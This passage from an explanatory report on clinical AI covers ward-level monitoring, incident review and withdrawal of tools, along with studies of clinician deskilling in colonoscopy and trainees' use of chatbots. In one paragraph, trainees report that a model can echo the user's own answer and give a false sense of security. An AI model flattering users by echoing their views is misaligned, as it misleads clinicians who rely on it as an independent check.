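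The hospital can avoid much of this by having some reviewers judge the case before they see the tool's answer. It should also keep a fixed set of cases whose answers date from before the tool was introduced. Even those answers can go out of date. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that in 2016 experts redefined sepsis based on organ dysfunction instead of general warning signs. Such a revision can change a tool's measured accuracy even if the software and the patients stay the same.

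### A procedure for comparison, review and withdrawal

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to a model the best test of whether it is safe to use. Most hospitals will not run one indefinitely, but they can keep a smaller comparison going:

1. Before the launch, record outcomes, staffing and appointment lengths, and name the person who can switch the tool off.
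2. Introduce the tool ward by ward in random order, as with a new sepsis alert.
3. After that, choose a few wards at random every six months to work without seeing the output for several weeks. The software continues to calculate its scores silently, and the usual protocols still apply.
4. For every patient, keep the score, the software version, whether staff saw the output and what they did next.
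5. Compare patients' outcomes first, then the tool's accuracy among patients whose clinicians did not see its output.

In the deterioration example, the comparison wards would have 100 deteriorations per 1,000 patients and the other wards would have 60. This difference would show the tool's benefit even though its measured accuracy had fallen. Detecting a difference this large takes about 720 patients per group by the formula used earlier for the Penda trial, before allowing for similarities between patients on the same ward. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 per group, so a small hospital would have to join with others or measure treatment errors instead.

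Turning a tool off for a few weeks doesn't recreate the ward from before the tool arrived, because staff may have learned from its advice or lost practice at working without it. The comparison measures the effect of removing the tool now, which is what the hospital needs to know when deciding whether to withdraw it. If good evidence shows that an alert saves lives, the hospital shouldn't withhold it just for monitoring, but can compare two thresholds or two versions instead.

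The comparison won't reveal rare failures, so the hospital also needs to review incidents. Reviewers should reconstruct what the clinician saw on the screen and when, which Penda could not do after the infant's death, and work out what a clinician without the tool would probably have done. Staff will mostly report bad advice they noticed, so reviewers should also look at patients who deteriorated without an alert. They should include cases where someone rightly rejected the tool's advice, because the next person may follow it.

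The hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of problem.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Output appears in the wrong patient's record, or alerts fail to appear | Switch the tool off at once and tell everyone who relies on it |
| Serious errors are concentrated in one group, such as dialysis patients | Hide the output for that group until a new test is satisfactory |
| Accuracy falls straight after an update | Return to the old version, or switch the tool off if the supplier can't restore it |
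| Accuracy falls gradually | Check outcomes in the comparison wards before deciding |
| An adequate comparison finds no benefit | Withdraw the tool, or keep it only for a use that has evidence |

Switching a tool off safely takes preparation. If a clinic cut appointments from twenty minutes to fifteen because of chart summaries, it has to lengthen them again on the day the summaries disappear, or clinicians will have neither the summary nor the time to read the record. The hospital also has to remove the tool's score from its protocols and targets, and tell staff what replaces it. At Stanford, someone would need to read 120 more charts a day. A hospital will find it much easier to withdraw the tool later if, before reassigning any staff, it deducts the cost of keeping this capacity from its estimated savings.

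## Keeping and testing clinicians' own competence

A hospital can switch off its chart summaries safely only if its clinicians can still read a chart without them. Experienced clinicians who use a tool for a long time may lose this skill through lack of unaided practice, a loss researchers call deskilling. Trainees who have always had the tool may never acquire the skill. Clinicians at any stage may also learn the tool's errors. For example, if a tool keeps ranking pneumonia above a clot in the lung when the findings favour a clot, its users may start to do the same without it.

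These effects need different tests. Deskilling appears as a decline in a clinician's unaided work over time. A trainee who never learned a skill won't show a decline, so the hospital has to compare that trainee with others who trained without the tool. Learned errors appear when clinicians working alone make the tool's characteristic mistakes.

Clinicians can also perform badly with a tool even when they have kept their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined the same scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their performance without the AI showed that they still had the skill. Changing how the AI presented its prompts might therefore have helped them, while more practice might not have.

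### What the full record teaches

Suppose a trainee reads the 74-year-old patient's notes from her admission in March. The first doctor suspected pneumonia and gave antibiotics. The next day another doctor noticed her swollen ankles, doubted the diagnosis and ordered a heart scan. A chart summary reduces this to "admitted with heart failure in March". From the notes, the trainee can learn how heart failure resembles an infection and which finding changed the doctors' minds. The trainee can also see how records go wrong, such as when a doctor copies an old medicine list or files an allergy letter where nobody looks.

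Nobody seems to have compared what trainees learn from full records with what they learn from summaries. Trainees might learn some things better from summaries, because long records are repetitive and the time saved could let them see more patients.

A clinician needs to know what a complete summary would contain to notice when one is wrong. Someone who knows that patients on warfarin need regular clotting tests will wonder why a summary mentions none. Noticing a missing alert takes similar knowledge, because the clinician has to suspect that clarithromycin might be unsafe with warfarin before looking it up. The clinician also has to know what the software doesn't read and ask the patient about it.

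### Colonoscopy before and after routine AI use in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software was automatically turned on for some days and off for others, so they could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction and the three months after.

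The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

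Detection fell in all four centres. The figures for the later period follow by subtraction from the published totals.

| Centre | Without AI, before its introduction | Without AI, after its introduction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
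| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Rates fell the most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it explains the overall fall only if rates across the whole group had been unusually high beforehand.

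### Other explanations for the fall

The study was observational, and other things changed when the software arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this heavier workload might be responsible instead of the AI. The study had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting each bowel, so it can't show whether they were hurrying.

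The patients may have changed too. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, although the later group was also slightly younger. The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps they had lost some skill and the software made up only part of the loss, or perhaps a heavier workload or different patients lowered detection on all days.

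Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. They also argue that other trends over time are an unlikely explanation for the fall, because such experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes a true loss of skill less likely.

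It is also uncertain whether patients were harmed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the study was too small to rule out a modest change.

If the effect is real, it could also distort trials that compare clinicians' work with and without a tool. In Poland, detection was 2.9 points higher with AI than without it during the later period, although that difference could be due to chance. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that the software had improved detection, even though the endoscopists had found more adenomas before they started using it. A hospital should therefore measure unaided performance before it installs a tool.

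### A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 mm.

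| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After AI was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of detection to 12% higher, which excludes a lasting loss as large as the central estimate from Poland. But the two studies counted different things, so if the Polish endoscopists mostly missed tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure could not have shown a similar loss.

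Both results could also be right, as Pedersen and colleagues explain. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the loss may fade once people work unaided again. The experienced group had time to recover, since their final colonoscopies took place about four months after the AI-assisted ones on average. For a hospital, an outage resembles the Polish study because clinicians suddenly have to work without a tool they used the day before, while withdrawing a tool for good is more like the Norwegian trial.

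A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian team summarises, also found no decline in detection when clinicians worked without AI. However, the clinicians' growing experience over those years could have hidden a loss of skill.

All of these studies concern finding growths in moving images. We can only infer from them how chart summaries or interaction alerts affect skill, because reading a record means working out which facts matter and how they fit together. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which searched the literature up to August 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

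### Students and trainees who reason with AI

Recent studies of clinical reasoning show how learners use AI, but not whether it weakens their unaided reasoning over time. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year US medical students a lecture on AI's limits and then a case to diagnose. The students, who had not yet begun hospital placements, ranked the possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained the most, though some would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

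Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both gave the AI higher influence ratings than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. That may be true, but a student can correctly report that the AI changed their mind without knowing whether the change was for the better. Asking students how confident they were in each change would test the conclusion more directly.

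Trainees in practice report using AI more cautiously. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Nine used it to check a view they had already formed. Some did so because, unlike in a hospital, they had no senior doctor nearby to ask. Trainees who use AI this way still make the first attempt at diagnosis themselves, which is the part that needs practice.

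But it doesn't make the check independent, because a model can echo the user's own answer. One trainee admitted looking mainly for confirmation, and nine described a false sense of security. Nine trainees also used their own medical knowledge to judge the model's suggestions, and one said that noticing a mistake takes some knowledge. A trainee who hasn't yet learned about a disease can't judge suggestions about it this way.

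Four of the 17 described or feared narrower learning, with trainees looking up the answer to one question instead of reading a chapter and picking up other things. Ten also said that AI helped them learn. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they can't show how often trainees form their own view first or what they will know in five years.

There is even less research on whether people learn to repeat a tool's errors. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, medical students wrote notes with an AI scribe, and their scores for describing the patient's main complaint fell. The researchers think a scribe set up to match the curriculum might have prevented this. Finding out whether the students had picked up a bad habit would require testing notes they later wrote without the scribe.

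### Fear of deskilling is not a measurement of it

Many clinicians expect AI to weaken their skills. Eleven of the German trainees worried about losing independent or critical thinking. For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven hospital physicians who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics. Some of them expected deskilling or automation bias. In the scribe study, 10 of 47 students thought the tool might make it harder to learn to write a good note.

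Such answers are evidence of opinion, and people may worry about a loss that never happens or fail to notice one that does. Surveys of how much students use AI also don't show whether a loss has occurred. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites an Austrian survey in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for their studies, and warns against treating such figures as direct evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning. According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, warnings that learners will accept AI's answers too readily come partly from viewpoint and survey papers.

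Opinions can still help a hospital decide what to test. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). This discomfort may mean that staff have lost a skill, or only that they dislike working more slowly. The hospital can find out which by testing staff without the tool.

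### The case for letting some skills lapse

Doctors have long given up skills when better methods came along. Laboratory machines now count most blood cells, and few people want doctors to keep practising the count with a microscope. Practice takes time away from patients, and if a tool is more accurate than a clinician, working without it may expose patients to errors it would have prevented.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at The MetroHealth System, spoke at the same summit as Poon. He said he once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection, and it implies that some patients still need open surgery.

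TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a *JAMA* viewpoint which argues that AI alone will probably outperform physicians, with or without AI, at cognitive tasks. It predicts that deskilling will widen the gap. Two of its writers, Neal Khosla of Curai Health and the investor Vinod Khosla, have commercial interests in the outcome, but their argument has some experimental support. In a trial with 50 physicians that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, compared with 76% for physicians with access to it and 74% for those without. Newer models are stronger, so a hospital can't assume that a clinician's check always improves the result, although the trial used written cases, which already contain the facts.

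Clinicians may also learn from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) retrospectively compared the independent colonoscopies of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. With so few people, differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists kept no clear gain once the AI was removed. At Penda, clinicians' first drafts of their plans triggered fewer red alerts as the study went on, so the software's regular feedback probably taught them something.

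### Deciding skill by skill

Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on what happens during outages, whether clinicians need it to catch the tool's errors, and how much time practice takes. As an invented example, a clinic has ten clinicians and 20,000 visits a year, and its chart summaries are unavailable for 1% of those visits. Clinicians who can no longer read a full record well make five extra serious errors per 100 visits during outages. When the tool is working, they notice 35% of its serious errors, while clinicians who have kept the skill notice 65%. To keep it, each clinician reads ten full records a month at ten minutes each, which adds up to 200 hours a year across the clinic.

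| | Summary seriously wrong in 2% of visits | Summary seriously wrong in 0.02% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors a year during outages | 10 | 10 |
| Extra summary errors a year that nobody catches | 119 | 1 |
| Hours of practice per error prevented | 1.6 | 18 |

With the less accurate tool, the skill mainly helps clinicians catch errors on ordinary days. With the more accurate one, the skill is mostly useful during outages, and the clinic might do better to train a few people well or keep a backup system. The case for letting a skill lapse therefore gets stronger as a tool improves, but only if the clinic has measured the tool's error rate. Finding no errors in a sample of 150 summaries isn't enough to reliably tell these two tools apart.

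The same reasoning leads to different answers for different skills.

| Skill | Without the tool | Cost of practice | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about allergies | Needed at once | Seconds per patient | Keep in every consultation |
| Recognising a deteriorating patient | Needed at once | Mostly part of ordinary care | Keep, and teach at the bedside |
| Working out a history from a full record | Often needed the same day | About ten minutes per record | Keep, with scheduled practice |
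| Remembering rare drug interactions | A drug reference will do | Very high, because there are so many | Let lapse, but keep the habit of looking them up |
| Calculating a routine score by hand | A paper chart or calculator will do | Low, but with little benefit | Let lapse |

### A programme of practice and testing

A hospital could start by choosing three or four skills for each specialty to maintain. For chart reading, the software could randomly pick two or three patients a week for each clinician and hide the summary until the clinician has read the record and listed the main problems. The clinician then compares the list with the summary before treating the patient, so the patient still benefits from the tool. Random selection prevents clinicians from practising only on short records. If clinicians note what the summary got wrong, this ten-minute exercise also helps the hospital check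 the tool.

Hiding interaction alerts could harm a real patient, so clinicians can instead enter orders for fictitious patients in a training copy of the EHR with the alerts turned off.

Trainees need more unaided cases than experienced doctors because they are still building the skill. For the first months of a placement, a supervisor might ask a trainee to assess every new patient without AI, then allow it for some patients. Controlling the hospital's software is not enough, because the German trainees mostly used AI on their personal devices. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US health system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. Nobody seems to have established how much unaided practice is enough, so a hospital should adjust the amount based on test results.

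The test of deference described earlier can also measure unaided competence, because clinicians answer alone before they see right or wrong advice. It should ask for a treatment decision as well as a diagnosis, because clinicians can get the diagnosis right and still follow wrong advice on treatment. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, when radiology residents correctly categorised a scan despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases.

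| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff do worse without the tool than before its introduction | Deskilling, or less effort | More unaided cases, then a retest |
| Trainees do worse without the tool than earlier trainees did | They never acquired the skill | Teach it before they use the tool |
| Unaided mistakes resemble the tool's known errors | Staff have learned those errors | Show them the errors and correct the tool |
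| Staff do well alone but miss the tool's errors | Deference | Change how and when the advice appears |

Detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 70% to 60% takes about 350 answers in each round of testing, or 18 cases for each of 20 clinicians. Allowing for differences between clinicians raises that number. The rounds should use different cases of similar difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?* also proposes audits of unaided competence, but as an idea that still needs testing. Managers should again keep individual results out of appraisals.

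Rehearsing outages tests the organisation as well as its staff. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) compares this preparation to pilots who still practise manual landings. A hospital needs to rehearse at least two situations, one in which only the summaries fail and clinicians have to read the record quickly, and one in which the whole EHR fails and they must question patients, telephone pharmacies and use paper charts. A first rehearsal could use fictitious patients with a hidden allergy or a dangerous combination of medicines, and measure how long staff take to find the problem. On a real ward, the hospital should add staff for the shift, keep safety alerts running and name someone who can end the exercise at once.

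### If competence came to mean supervising AI

Professional bodies have begun to define a physician's work by responsibilities instead of tasks. According to TechTarget, a framework from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society includes clinical judgement and the safe use of AI among those responsibilities, and is not meant to preserve every task physicians perform today. If training bodies followed this approach, examiners might give candidates a patient's record and an AI summary and ask what the summary omits. They might also ask whether to act on a sepsis alert, or when to stop using a tool altogether. Six of the German trainees wanted seminars showing them AI's mistakes, and these would be useful preparation.

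Examiners should give separate marks in such an exam for accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice, as in the tests of deference. A single mark for accuracy can rank a candidate who checks nothing above one who catches every AI error. Suppose the AI is right in 18 of 20 cases. A candidate who copies every answer scores 90%, while one who catches both errors but wrongly rejects good advice in three cases scores 85%.

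They should also keep an unaided section. A candidate may spot planted errors by learning what examiners tend to plant, yet be unable to assess a patient whose summary is wrong in a new way. If the *JAMA* viewpoint proved right about a task, supervision would no longer improve the result, so an exam in supervising that task would test a skill patients didn't need.

An exam that tests how well clinicians supervise AI also depends on examiners who can work without it, because someone has to read the full record to decide what the summary should have said. Examiners who had learned only to supervise the tool could mark its omissions as correct.
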